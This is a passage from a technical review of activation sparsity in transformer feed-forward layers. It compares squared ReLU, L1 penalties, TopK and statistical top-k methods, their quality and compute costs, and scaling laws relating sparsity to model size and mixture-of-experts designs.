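For interpretability, removing negligible neurons is reasonable if the model keeps its performance without them. A researcher could then explain each prediction with only the neurons that matter. But removing them causes a small additional loss in quality.

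Squaring also makes large activations larger relative to the rest, so one that is 100 times the typical size becomes 10,000 times the typical size. Shvetsov and colleagues found that squared ReLU balanced sparsity and accuracy well in GPT-nano but greatly amplified activation spikes, which are isolated, extremely large values in the middle layers. Such values are difficult to store in low-precision number formats, and a single neuron with a spike could dominate a layer's output.

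### What NVIDIA's use of squared ReLU shows

Squared ReLU is now used well beyond research experiments. Zhu and colleagues list several NVIDIA Nemotron models from 2024 and 2025 that use it, including Nemotron-H-8B, whose feed-forward activations are about 93% zeros. They also list Modded-NanoGPT, an open project in which contributors compete to train a small GPT model as quickly as possible.

These cases show that squared ReLU works at scales far beyond the 1.3 billion parameters of Zhang and colleagues' test. A large developer is unlikely to keep using an activation function for several generations of models if it makes them much worse. Modded-NanoGPT's use of squared ReLU is also evidence, because any contributor who found that SwiGLU trained the model faster would have a reason to switch. But the project's goal is fast training, so squared ReLU could be the better choice there even if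 the model learned slightly less per step, as long as each step was faster.

Neither the adoption of squared ReLU by some developers nor the popularity of SwiGLU among others shows which is better. A company might accept a slightly higher loss for cheaper inference, simpler layers or continuity with its earlier models. Nemotron-H also differs from Llama and Qwen in its training data and its Mamba layers, so comparing their benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of the activation function.

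To measure the difference, a developer would have to train a second Nemotron with SwiGLU, on the same data and with the same number of parameters, and compare the losses precisely. If the squared-ReLU model's loss were only 0.5% higher, it would perform like a SwiGLU model trained with about 10% less compute, but benchmark scores would probably not reveal a gap that small.

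## Training under a sparsity penalty or a TopK limit

Training with ReLU or squared ReLU makes a model sparse as a side effect, but it doesn't let researchers choose how many neurons are active. The number can be hundreds per layer, or more than a thousand in Nemotron-H-8B. To reduce it, researchers can add a penalty during training that raises the loss when activations are large, or train with a TopK rule, which lets only k neurons per layer pass on their values.

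### How a penalty turns small activations into zeros

Cetin and colleagues, from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, trained gated ReLU models from scratch with an L1 penalty. Song, Han and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in *ProSparse* to convert models that were already trained. Cetin and colleagues' penalty is a strength λ times the average absolute activation over all tokens, neurons and layers. *ProSparse* adds up the activations instead of averaging them, so the λ values in the two papers aren't comparable.

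A simplified case explains why the penalty produces exact zeros and not just smaller numbers. Suppose the prediction loss on some token is lowest when a neuron's activation is a, and that moving the activation to h raises this loss by ½c(h − a)², where c measures how much the neuron matters. If each unit of activation adds λ to the total loss, the best h minimises

½c(h − a)² + λh

which gives

h = max(0, a − λ/c)

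The penalty subtracts λ/c from each activation, and any activation smaller than λ/c becomes zero. If λ/c is 0.3, activations of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 become 1.7, 0.2 and 0. A penalty on the square of the activation would shrink all three by the same factor and leave none at zero. In a real model the penalty acts through weights that all tokens share, so training can't adjust each activation separately, but it still switches off neurons that contribute little and somewhat weakens those that remain active.

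### Fewer than 30 active neurons per layer

Cetin and colleagues trained eight versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, with the penalty weight λ ranging from zero to 0.0001. Without a penalty, an average of 911 neurons per layer were active, so 84% of the values were zero, though the paper describes this as "more than 20% sparsity". At the strongest penalty, the average was less than one active neuron per layer.

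The paper recommends a sparsity penalty weight (λ) of 0.00002, which left 29 neurons active and lowered the average score on seven multiple-choice tasks from 46.4% to 46.2%. It then uses the same λ at three other model sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Active count with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 10B | 40.4% | 40.4% | 39 |
| 1B | 20B | 44.6% | 44.7% | – |
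| 1.5B | 30B | 46.4% | 46.2% | 29 |
| 2B | 40B | 49.1% | 48.8% | 24 |

The number of active neurons per layer falls as the models grow, which Cetin and colleagues take as a sign that larger models support sparsity better. However, they made the models larger by adding layers rather than widening them. Assuming standard attention layers, the parameter counts imply roughly 8 layers in the smallest model and 37 in the largest. The number of active neurons per token across the whole model would then rise from about 300 to about 900.

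Even 900 active neurons per token is very low compared with roughly 25,000 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty and about 37,500 in Nemotron-H-8B. Of the language models covered so far, those trained with the penalty come closest to having few enough active neurons for a person to examine each one that contributed to a prediction.

The recommended penalty is close to the point where performance starts to decline. Cetin and colleagues saw this decline once fewer than about 0.5% of neurons were active, or 28 neurons in layers of this width. They also report essentially no drop in task performance up to a λ of 0.00003, but their detailed results contradict this. At that setting, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.8% in the gated model and from 46.6% to 44.7% in a version with plain layers.

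### The cost in loss and training compute

At the recommended setting, task accuracy barely changed, but the loss on text rose 1.9%, from 2.255 to 2.297 nats. Cetin and colleagues call an increase of up to 2% negligible. By the quick conversion, a 2% increase is equivalent to wasting a third of the training compute. A commercial developer would probably not consider that negligible, though a researcher building a model to study might accept it.

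That comparison is with a ReLU model, but most developers would use SiLU, so the SiLU model is the better dense baseline. The table includes it, along with two variants of the training method. The last column expresses each loss as an equivalent reduction in the SiLU model's training compute.

| Version of the 1.5B model | Active count | Loss | Accuracy | Equivalent cut in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
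| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% | – |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% | 1.1× |
| ReLU, λ = 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% | 1.7× |
| ReLU, λ = 0.00002, dead neurons reset | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% | 1.7× |
| ReLU, λ = 0.0003, introduced gradually | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% | 1.6× |

The sparse model's loss is 0.057 nats higher than the SiLU model's. About a quarter of this increase comes from using ReLU and the rest from the penalty. With the Chinchilla exponent and floor, the increase would be equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.7.

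The penalty lowered accuracy surprisingly little given how much it raised the loss. Replacing SiLU with ReLU raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.03 nats for each percentage point of accuracy lost. At that rate, the 0.042 nats added by the penalty would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 points, but it fell by only 0.2. This is unlikely to be chance, because the accuracy drop was small at all four model sizes.

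The choice of tasks may explain part of it. All seven test commonsense reasoning or school-level science, the kinds of questions that suffered least in the deletion experiments. On CommonsenseQA, every model scored between 18% and 23%, about what random guessing would give on its five-option questions, so that task couldn't have shown any harm. None of the tasks required a long answer, as in mathematics or programming, where deletion did the most damage. The loss covers all kinds of text, so it is the safer guide to how much sparsity harms quality here.

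The models were also trained fairly briefly, on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,000 for Google's Gemma-2 2B. A model trained for longer may make fuller use of its neurons, in which case limiting it to 29 active neurons per layer could hurt its performance more. Cetin and colleagues didn't test this.

### Dead neurons under a penalty

A strong penalty can permanently deactivate some neurons, since a ReLU neuron that never fires gets no gradient. Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as dead at a training step if it was inactive on all of that step's roughly one million tokens. At the recommended λ, more than 30% of neurons died, most of them within the first 1,000 of about 30,000 steps, and more died under stronger penalties.

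Dead neurons waste parameters and, as in OPT, make a layer look sparser than it is. With 30% of a layer's neurons dead, an average of 0.51% across all its neurons means the live ones are active on about 0.74% of tokens.

Cetin and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained without a penalty for 5,000 steps and then raised λ steadily over the next 5,000. This prevented almost all neuron deaths, but the number of active neurons rose slowly during the rest of training and ended at 108, even though the final λ was 15 times the recommended value. Raising λ further made training unstable. The model with 108 active neurons had almost the same loss as the one with 29, so the additional neurons helped very little.

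That contrasts with *ProSparse*, in which gradually increasing the penalty worked much better than keeping it constant. Song, Han and colleagues started from a trained model that already relied on many of its neurons, so a sudden penalty may have done more damage than it would to a model with random weights, which has not yet learned anything.

The other remedy resets dead neurons. After every training step, the researchers took each neuron whose gate had stayed negative and moved its gate weights a tenth of the way towards new random values:

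new weights = 0.9 × old weights + 0.1 × random noise

The noise has the same spread as the initial weights. Repeating this shrinks the old weights until the neuron begins to fire on some tokens and can learn again. It revived almost a third of the neurons, leaving very few dead, and kept the active count at 29. Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, but the loss didn't improve, so the rise may be chance. The limit on how many neurons could be active at once probably mattered more than the number available to choose from.

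### TopK in place of a penalty

TopK lets researchers choose the number of active neurons in advance, whereas a penalty controls it only indirectly and they learn the number after training. Li and colleagues added a TopK step after the ReLU in T5 and ViT, without changing the other training settings.

A k of 64 was enough for T5 to come close to the normal model's accuracy at filling in missing text, while ViT needed a k of 256. Accuracy dropped by around 0.3% for the 3-billion-parameter T5 with a k of 128 and for ViT with a k of 256. The scaling-law conversion doesn't apply to these drops because it uses loss, not accuracy.

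The same models were already sparse without these limits, so the limits were less strict than they may seem. An ordinary T5-Base had an average of 83 active neurons per layer, and an ordinary ViT had 194. A k of 256 is above ViT's average, so it only removed activations in the densest cases. A k of 64 was a tighter limit for T5-Base, whose densest layer had averaged 369 active neurons. The results mostly show that a model can do without its occasional dense activations, and are weaker evidence of how far sparsity can go beyond what ReLU already provides.

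In some tests the limit helped. A ViT with a TopK limit of 128 classified ordinary photographs about as accurately as the normal version (74.83% against 74.85%). When Li and colleagues replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, the limited model scored 30.8% and the normal one 25.4%. The normal model began memorising the wrong labels partway through training, while the limited one kept improving. The limited model was also more accurate on noisy images, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Li and colleagues did not run these tests on a language model.

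### The Spark Transformer

The Spark Transformer (You et al.), a modified Gemma-2 2B, brought TopK to a modern gated model. Simply adding TopK to the standard gated layers lowered quality considerably, as the comparison of activation functions showed. The Spark Transformer avoids most of that loss by changing how each neuron uses its input. It also replaces exact TopK with an approximation called statistical top-k, which needs no sorting.

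The layer's input is a vector of 2,304 numbers. In an ordinary gated layer, both the gate and the up-projection of every neuron read all of it. In the Spark Transformer, the gate reads only the first 1,024 numbers and the up-projection reads the other 1,280. The layer then works in three steps:

1. It computes the gate's dot product for all 13,824 neurons, using the shorter input.
2. It finds a threshold that about 8% of these values exceed, subtracts the threshold from every value, and sets negative results to zero.
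3. For the neurons that remain, about 1,106, it applies GELU, multiplies by the up-projection and adds the output weights. It skips this work for all the others.

The gate therefore predicts, with little computation, which neurons the layer needs. The shorter inputs also require fewer weights, which let You and colleagues widen the layer from 9,216 to 13,824 neurons while keeping the parameter count the same. Computation in the feed-forward layers falls by 72%.

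The threshold in step 2 relies on the values roughly following a normal distribution, as they do when the weights are random:

threshold = mean + standard deviation × Q(1 − k/d)

Here d is the number of neurons, and Q(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For 8% active neurons, Q(0.92) is about 1.41. If the values for some token have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is about 1.8, so a value of 3.0 becomes 1.2 and a value of 1.5 becomes zero. Computing the mean and standard deviation takes about two operations per neuron, far fewer than sorting.

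The layer subtracts the threshold from surviving values because otherwise a tiny change in a value near the threshold could switch the output between zero and 1.8, which makes training by gradients harder. The L1 penalty in the simplified case above did the same subtraction, but here the layer sets the threshold separately for each token to reach the intended count. Trained activations are only approximately normal, but the active share stayed close to 8% throughout training.

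The Spark Transformer (You et al.) was trained with the full Gemma-2 recipe of 2 trillion tokens and scored 0.9% below Gemma-2 on benchmarks. The full-length training makes this result much stronger evidence than experiments on briefly trained models. However, the 0.9% gap reflects the whole architecture, which also limits each token's attention to at most 256 other tokens. In shorter runs, the change to attention slightly improved the training loss, while the change to the feed-forward layers slightly worsened it. The sparse feed-forward layers alone may therefore reduce quality slightly more than the combined result suggests.

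Spark Transformer reports the unexpected result that the predictor improved quality as well as saving computation. Part of the reason may be that the Spark layer is wider than a standard Gemma-2 layer. With 8% of neurons active, the Spark layer uses 1,106 neurons per token, whereas the standard layer would use about 737.

For interpretability, 1,106 active neurons per layer is still a lot. It adds up to nearly 29,000 per token across the model's 26 layers, more than in Cetin and colleagues' ReLU model trained without any penalty. The Spark Transformer could not become much sparser without losing quality. In tests covering the first 5% of training, activating between 5% and 10% of neurons worked about equally well, but activating only 3% (about 415 per layer) raised the training loss.

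### Use in Gemma 3n

Google has used this kind of sparsity in a released model, Gemma 3n. Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* presents it as an efficient model for phones and other mobile devices, with 5 or 8 billion parameters depending on the version. The Transformers software library's guide, *Gemma3n*, lists statistical top-k among the model's features and links this method to the Spark Transformer.

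Only some of Gemma 3n's layers are sparse. In the larger version, E4B, the first 10 of 35 layers have 95% sparsity and the other 25 have none, according to the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B* page. Each layer has 16,384 neurons, so about 819 are active in each sparse layer. The total number of active neurons falls by only 27%, to roughly 418,000 per token. The smaller version, E2B, also has 10 sparse layers, out of 30, according to the documentation's *Gemma3n E2B* page.

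These documents don't explain why only the early layers are sparse or compare the model with a dense version. Early layers may need fewer neurons, since Voita and colleagues found many dead neurons in the first half of OPT. But in Cetin and colleagues' penalised model, activity peaked around the sixth layer, which would be among Gemma 3n's sparse ones. Gemma 3n shows that a major developer considered 95% sparsity acceptable in part of a commercial model, but not how much that sparsity reduces quality or whether the remaining layers could be equally sparse.

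### Variable counts and fixed limits

With a sparsity penalty, a model can use many neurons on a difficult token and few on an easy one. If nine easy tokens need 10 neurons each and one hard token needs 200, the average is 29. A TopK limit of 29 would give each easy token 19 neurons it doesn't need and leave the hard token 171 short.

Cetin and colleagues found differences of this kind in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. In each layer, the token that activated the most neurons often activated more than ten times the average, or several hundred. Even under the strongest penalty, when the average was below one, a few tokens activated several hundred. The tokens that activated the fewest neurons included fragments of web addresses, such as "doi" and "gov", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to predict. Words that carry more information,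 such as "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde", activated the most. The model also used far more neurons on the first few tokens of a text, where it had little context.

Letting the number of active neurons vary by token should in principle work at least as well as fixing it at the same average, because a variable allocation can still give every token the same number. However, an L1 penalty may not find the best allocation, because it penalizes the size of activations and so also shrinks the activations of neurons that stay active.

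The two studies of recent architectures seem to favour the penalty, though they aren't directly comparable. The Spark Transformer got worse at 415 active neurons per layer, while the penalised models had 24 to 39. But You et al. wanted almost no increase in training loss, whereas Cetin et al. accepted 2%. The models also differed in width, data and length of training. None of these teams compared the losses of a penalised model and a TopK model with the same average number of active neurons, which would be needed to measure how much flexibility helps.

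Interpretability researchers might prefer a fixed limit even if it lowers quality somewhat. Under a sparsity penalty, the tokens with the most information tend to activate the most neurons, so explaining an interesting prediction takes more work than the average count suggests. With TopK, no token can activate more than k neurons. Statistical top-k approximates this limit, but its count can vary somewhat when the values aren't normally distributed. But a fixed k also forces the model to use more neurons than easy tokens need, and the extra neurons may have no clear role.

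### The cost in training time

TopK can also make training much slower. AI chips do most of their arithmetic in matrix-multiplication units, which can't sort, so much slower units have to find the largest values. Chong You and colleagues tested the standard approximate top-k function in JAX, Google's software library for training models. It slowed training more than tenfold, even when it only had to find half of the true top entries. Statistical top-k added very little time.

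Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*, measured how long it takes to find the largest 2% of activations in a feed-forward layer of Gemma 2 9B. On a Google TPU, an exact search took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the activations, and on an NVIDIA A100 it took 4.8 times as long. The standard approximate method, designed to find 95% of the true top entries, took nine times as long as the multiplication on the TPU.

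That method divides the activations into buckets, keeps the largest value in each, and sorts only those. It misses a value whenever two of the top k land in the same bucket, so it needs many buckets. To find 95% of the top 512 values among 24,576, its formula requires about 10,000 buckets, which leaves almost half of the values to sort.

Samaga and colleagues keep several values from each bucket instead of one. If the top entries are spread at random, keeping four values from each of 256 buckets finds about 96% of them and leaves only 1,024 values to sort. This takes more comparisons per bucket, but the chip can do many of them while its matrix units are running.

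The method was timed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that has plain squared-ReLU layers and keeps 512 of the 24,576 neurons in each layer. The times cover the forward and backward passes through one feed-forward block.

| Method | Time per feed-forward block |
|---|---|
| Dense, no TopK | 33 ms |
| Older approximate TopK | 89 ms |
| Newer approximate TopK | 38 ms |

An attention block took another 16 ms, so the newer method slowed a full transformer block by about 10%, while the older one made it more than twice as slow. Samaga and colleagues measured only speed in this experiment, so it doesn't show how well a model with 512 active neurons per layer would perform.

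An L1 penalty avoids TopK's search for the largest activations, because ReLU sets values to zero without comparing neurons. Using software that skips the zeros, Cetin and colleagues trained their penalised 2-billion-parameter model 22% faster than the dense one, partly because the memory saved let them process more text at once. Their smallest penalised model trained 1.5% slower than its dense counterpart.

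## How the cost changes with sparsity, model size and training data

Most of the drops in quality reported so far were each measured on one model at one level of sparsity. To estimate the drop for a model that hasn't been trained, researchers train many models and fit a curve to the results. Some measure how sparse a model can get for a fixed drop in quality, while others measure how much the loss rises at a fixed level of sparsity.

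### Sparsity at a fixed quality cost

Luo and colleagues fixed the quality cost at a 1% rise in perplexity. They chose which neurons to drop with a measure called CETT, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Let nᵢ be the vector that neuron i adds to the layer's output, and let D be the set of neurons for which this vector is shorter than some threshold. Then

CETT = |sum of nᵢ over the neurons in D| / |sum of nᵢ over all neurons|

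This is the relative error in the layer's output after dropping the neurons in D. Small contributions partly cancel, so dropping many neurons can cause little error. For example, suppose a layer's output has length 10, and we drop 100 neurons that each contribute a vector of length 0.2 in a random direction. The sum of these vectors has length about 2, rather than the 20 it would have if they all pointed the same way, so the CETT is about 0.2.

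Every layer gets the same CETT, so layers can differ in sparsity. At equal sparsity, this raised perplexity less than using the same k or the same activation threshold in every layer.

Like other deletion tests, this one leaves out any quality lost by choosing ReLU over SiLU and gives the model no chance to adapt.

### More data makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models denser

Luo and colleagues trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, one with ReLU and one with SiLU at each size, and measured the active share of neurons as training went on. With D as the number of training tokens in billions, these curves fitted best:

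ReLU: A(D) = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α)

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α

A₀ is the share that the model approaches with unlimited data. Under ReLU the second term is added and shrinks with more data, so the active share falls. Under SiLU it is subtracted and shrinks, so the active share rises. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, the fitted constants give these values:

| Activation function | 10B tokens | 100B tokens | Limit |
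|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9.8% active | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| SiLU | 32.4% active | 37.6% | 38.2% |

Across the five sizes, the limits are 6.1–7.8% for ReLU and 38–41% for SiLU. A ReLU model therefore uses about a fifth as many neurons as a SiLU model at the same 1% rise in perplexity. Sparsity also kept changing after the training loss had nearly levelled off, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that neurons were still specialising.

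As a test, they trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters on almost 800 billion tokens. The same kind of curve fitted the model's active share well, with a limit of 6.48% (93.52% sparsity). On that curve, the active share fell from 9.1% after 100 billion tokens almost to the limit by the end of training.

The test supports the shape of the curve and the rough value of the limit. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the whole curve in advance, because the constants vary widely between models. The exponent α is 0.10 for the smallest ReLU model and 1.53 for the largest.

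### What a larger allowance costs

A model can be even sparser if researchers accept a rise in perplexity of more than 1%. Luo and colleagues also tested limits of 5% and 10%. The table shows the average drop in task scores across their ten smaller models. Values in the compute column come from the quick conversion at a loss of 2.5 nats.

| Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Equivalent cut in compute | Drop in commonsense | Drop in reading comprehension |
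|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1.1× | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 0.049 | 1.5× | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 10% | 0.095 | 2.1× | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |

The same rise in perplexity hurt the SiLU models more than the ReLU models. When perplexity rose by 10%, the SiLU models lost an average of 4.7 points on reading comprehension, while the ReLU models lost 2.6.

### TopK on the input of every weight matrix

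In *Q-Sparse*, Wang and colleagues chose the sparsity in advance and measured the loss. They trained models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters and applied TopK to the input of every weight matrix, in the attention layers as well as the FFN:

Y = (X ⊙ M) Wᵀ

X is the input and W is the weight matrix. M is a mask that is 1 at the k entries of X with the largest absolute values and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The feed-forward layers are gated and apply squared ReLU to the gate.

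Ordinary gradient descent trains such a model poorly because a dropped entry gets no gradient. This happens at every matrix, so the gradient shrinks on its way from the output to the early layers. At 50% sparsity, Wang and colleagues found that gradients in the early layers were much smaller than in a dense model.

Their remedy is the straight-through estimator, which applies the mask when the model computes its output but ignores it when computing gradients. An entry too small to be among the top k has no effect on the output, but it still gets the gradient it would have had without the mask. If a larger value would reduce the loss, training can raise the entry until TopK keeps it.

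In a 300-million-parameter model, removing the estimator or replacing TopK with ReLU made the loss considerably worse. In Lomeli and colleagues' 2025 experiments with random mixtures of SiLU and ReLU, the model also did better when inactive neurons could still learn.

### A worked example from the fitted law

Wang and colleagues fitted the loss of a model with N parameters and sparsity S as

L(N, S) = E + A(S) / N^α, where A(S) = B + C · exp(β / (1 − S))

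Their constants are E = 1.86, B = 0.01, C = 1.89, α = 0.10 and β = 0.05. They don't give the unit of N, so ratios between models are safer to calculate than absolute losses.

For a dense model, A(0) is 0.01 + 1.89 × e^0.05, or about 2.00. At 50% sparsity it is 0.01 + 1.89 × e^0.1, or about 2.10, so the part of the loss above the floor E is 5.1% larger. A dense model with the same loss would be smaller by a factor of 1.051^(1/0.10), or about 1.64. By this law, a 7-billion-parameter model at 50% sparsity has the same loss as a dense model with about 4.3 billion parameters.

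| Sparsity of a 7B model | Rise in loss above the floor | Equally good dense model | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.4% | 5.0B | 4.2B |
| 50% | 5.1% | 4.3B | 3.5B |
| 60% | 7.7% | 3.3B | 2.8B |
| 80% | 22% | 1.0B | 1.4B |

The decline in model quality grows much faster than the sparsity. Raising sparsity from 40% to 80% multiplies the extra loss by more than six. The decline also accelerated in Wang and colleagues' conversions of Mistral 7B, where average accuracy was 0.9 points below the unconverted control's at 46% overall sparsity and 2.9 points below it at 58%.

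Wang and colleagues say that models with about 40% sparsity match dense models of the same size, but by their own scaling law such a model performs only as well as a dense one 28% smaller. Both can be true if "match" means that the loss curves look alike. For a dense model whose loss is 0.5 nats above the floor, a 3.4% rise in that excess is only 0.017 nats, which is hard to see on a plot.

The law shouldn't be extended to 90% sparsity, where it would make the 7-billion-parameter model equivalent to a dense one with 0.08 billion parameters. The calculation raises a ratio to the tenth power, so the rounding of β alone could put that figure anywhere from 0.05 to 0.12 billion. These sparsity percentages also cover the inputs of every matrix, so they aren't comparable with the 90% sparsity that other teams report for FFN neurons only.

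### How fast the gap narrows with size

By the same law, the gap between a sparse and a dense model of equal size is proportional to N^(−0.10). A model ten times larger has a 21% smaller gap, and halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that a large enough sparse model can eventually match a dense one, but at this rate it would have to be far larger than any existing model.

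The narrowing also disappears if the gap between sparse and dense models is measured in model size. The factor of 1.64 doesn't depend on N, so a half-sparse model with 700 billion parameters would still perform like a dense one 1.64 times smaller. The gap in nats shrinks only because all differences in loss shrink as models approach the loss floor.

*Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *Q-Sparse*, tested more combinations of model size, sparsity and training length. The team trained models from scratch with squared ReLU in the FFN, and with TopK and the straight-through estimator for the other matrices. They again found that the gap to dense models narrows as models get larger and grows nonlinearly with sparsity. They also found that the gap hardly depends on the number of training tokens, so a short run should give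 a fair estimate of the gap in a longer one.

### Longer training after a conversion

The gap depends much more on training length when a model starts dense and becomes sparse later. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, December 2026) reported the side-by-side comparison that the earlier conversion studies lacked. The researchers pretrained SiLU models on about 80 tokens per parameter, then replaced SiLU with a function that is zero for negative inputs and equal to SiLU for positive ones. An L1 penalty pushed the models towards 90% sparsity. After each step, the researchers multiplied the penalty's weight by 1.03 if the model was not sparse enough and divided it by 1.03 if it was too sparse. Control models kept SiLU and had the same further training.

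The table shows the loss of a model with 0.81 billion parameters, which ended up 89% sparse in every case.

| Tokens per parameter after the switch | SiLU control | Sparse model | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.178 | 2.214 | 0.036 |
| 30 | 2.169 | 2.197 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 2.162 | 2.185 | 0.023 |
| 60 | 2.161 | 2.179 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 2.145 | 2.160 | 0.015 |

Longer training more than halved the gap but didn't close it. This is consistent with the finding that training length hardly matters for models trained sparse from the start, because the part of the gap caused by switching from dense to sparse activations can fade while the part caused by sparsity itself remains.

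The final gap is small, at 0.015 nats. By the quick conversion, that is equivalent to training the dense model with 1.15 times less compute. The sparse model uses about 560 of its 5,120 neurons per layer, and its average score on 12 tasks was only 0.4 points below the control's. The drop was 1.6 points when Lomeli and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B, a finished model from another developer, so the 0.4-point drop may not hold for models with a different training history.

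### Why studies disagree about model size

Several teams report that larger models are sparser, while Luo and colleagues found almost no effect of size. They held different things fixed.

| Study | Held fixed | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Ordinary ReLU training | Smaller share of nonzero values |
| Zhu and colleagues | Squared ReLU, but in two unrelated models | Smaller share of nonzero values |
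| Szatkowski and colleagues | 99% of original accuracy after deletion | Mostly higher critical sparsity |
| Cetin and colleagues | Penalty strength and layer width | Fewer active neurons per layer |
| Lomeli and colleagues (2026) | Penalty strength | Smaller active share |
| Luo and colleagues | 1% rise in perplexity, unlimited data | About the same active share |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Sparsity | Smaller loss gap |

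Luo and colleagues' result describes the sparsity a model would approach with unlimited training data, and real models stop short of that limit. They found that small models approach their limits faster, even with the same amount of data relative to their size. Their explanation is that neurons specialise in similar proportions at every size, but a larger layer has far more ways to divide up its neurons and so takes longer to settle. Two models can therefore differ in sparsity because one is further along in training, rather than because one is larger.

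The active share also depends on the model's shape. When Luo and colleagues varied the proportions of a 0.1-billion-parameter model, deeper and narrower versions had a lower active share. The share rose linearly with the ratio of residual-stream width to number of layers, up to a ratio of about 114, and then stayed near 8%. Very deep, narrow models trained poorly, which limits how far engineers can lower the active share this way. Luo and colleagues kept the ratio nearly constant when they compared model sizes, but Cetin and colleagues enlarged their models by adding layers, which lowers the ratio. The change in shape may therefore explain part of the fall in Cetin and colleagues' active counts.

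If the percentage of active neurons stays constant, a larger model has more of them active in each layer. Luo and colleagues made each layer 2.5 times as wide as the residual stream, so the parameter counts imply about 1,900 neurons per layer in the 0.1-billion-parameter model and 5,500 in the 2.4-billion one. At their sparsity limits, about 120 and 360 neurons per layer would be active. In Lomeli and colleagues' 2026 models, at one penalty strength, sparsity rose from 81% at 0.07 billion parameters to 89% at 0.81 billion, but the number of active neurons per layer also rose, from about 390 to 580.

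It is also unclear whether larger models are less affected by a given sparsity. In the 2026 conversion study, 89% sparsity raised the loss by 0.68% in the 0.81-billion-parameter model and by 0.54% in the 5.79-billion-parameter model. By the quick conversion, these increases are equivalent to using 1.15 and 1.11 times less compute. With the floor of 1.05 nats and its exponent of 0.074, both factors are about 1.2. With the Chinchilla constants, they are 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean the larger model is affected more. The 1.9 is probably too high because the larger model's loss is very close to the Chinchilla floor, but even the direction of the trend depends on the choice of floor.

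Lomeli and colleagues also measured how much further training a converted model needed to return to the loss it had before the switch. In five models with 0.07 to 1.84 billion parameters, this took 30 to 40 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend by model size.

### How the choice of baseline decides the answer

According to the *Q-Sparse* law, the half-sparse model with 7 billion parameters performs like a dense model with 4.3 billion. It is therefore worse than a dense model with 7 billion parameters, but better than one with 3.5 billion, the number the sparse model uses per token.

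An engineer who pays for each generated token may reasonably prefer the second comparison. Wang and colleagues used it to calculate the best sparsity for a given number of active parameters. If the tiny constant B is ignored, the loss is lowest when 1 − S equals β/α, which gives a sparsity of 50% with the rounded constants and 45.58% with their exact ones. At 80% sparsity, the model uses 1.4 billion parameters per token but performs like a dense model with 1.0 billion, so it is worse than a dense model on this comparison too.

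A third possible baseline is a dense model with the same training compute. Wang and colleagues treat sparse and dense models of the same size as needing equal training compute, so for their method this baseline is the same as a dense model with equal total parameters. The two baselines differ for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, the most common kind of sparse language model.

An MoE model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model skips the other experts during training too, so a developer can add experts without adding much training compute. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the number of parameters and the compute per token as two separate sources of a model's capacity.

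Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a law to MoE models with up to 79 billion parameters in total and 2.7 billion active. Here S is the share of parameters that a token doesn't use:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ · G^η)

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and G measures how finely the layer is split into experts. More parameters lower the loss, and the last two terms add a penalty for sparsity.

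One example is a model with 5 billion parameters that uses 10% of them per token, with G set to 4. If N and D are plain counts, Sarkar and colleagues' constants give the following differences between this model and three less sparse models, each of which uses half its parameters per token.

| Held equal | Competitor | Loss of the 90% sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, tokens and training compute | 1B parameters | 0.10 nats lower |
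| Total parameters and tokens | 5B parameters | 0.05 nats higher |
| Total parameters and training compute | 5B parameters, 100B tokens against 500B | 0.08 nats lower |

The same sparse model does better in two comparisons and worse in one. In the last row, it does better because it needs a fifth of the compute per token, so it can train on five times as much text. Sarkar and colleagues found that, at a fixed training budget, loss kept falling as sparsity rose to about 98%, the highest level in their data. The best sparsity was lower only when they also counted the overhead of running so many experts on real hardware.

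The law from Sarkar and colleagues differs from the *Q-Sparse* law on very large models. Its term c/(1 − S)^λ doesn't shrink as models grow, so going from 50% to 90% sparsity would raise the loss by at least 0.04 nats at any size. But they report that their data determine c, λ and e only in combination, so it is far from certain that this increase persists in very large models.

Comparing models with equal total parameters is the most relevant way to measure how much sparsity itself reduces performance, but MoE studies seldom do this. According to *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025), people expect the dense model to perform better because it uses its full capacity. Luo and colleagues did compare a 0.1-billion-parameter MoE model with an ordinary transformer at equal total parameters, training both on the same amount of data. At equal sparsity, the MoE model had clearly higher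 perplexity. MoE models select whole experts, which is a coarser restriction than letting each neuron switch off independently.

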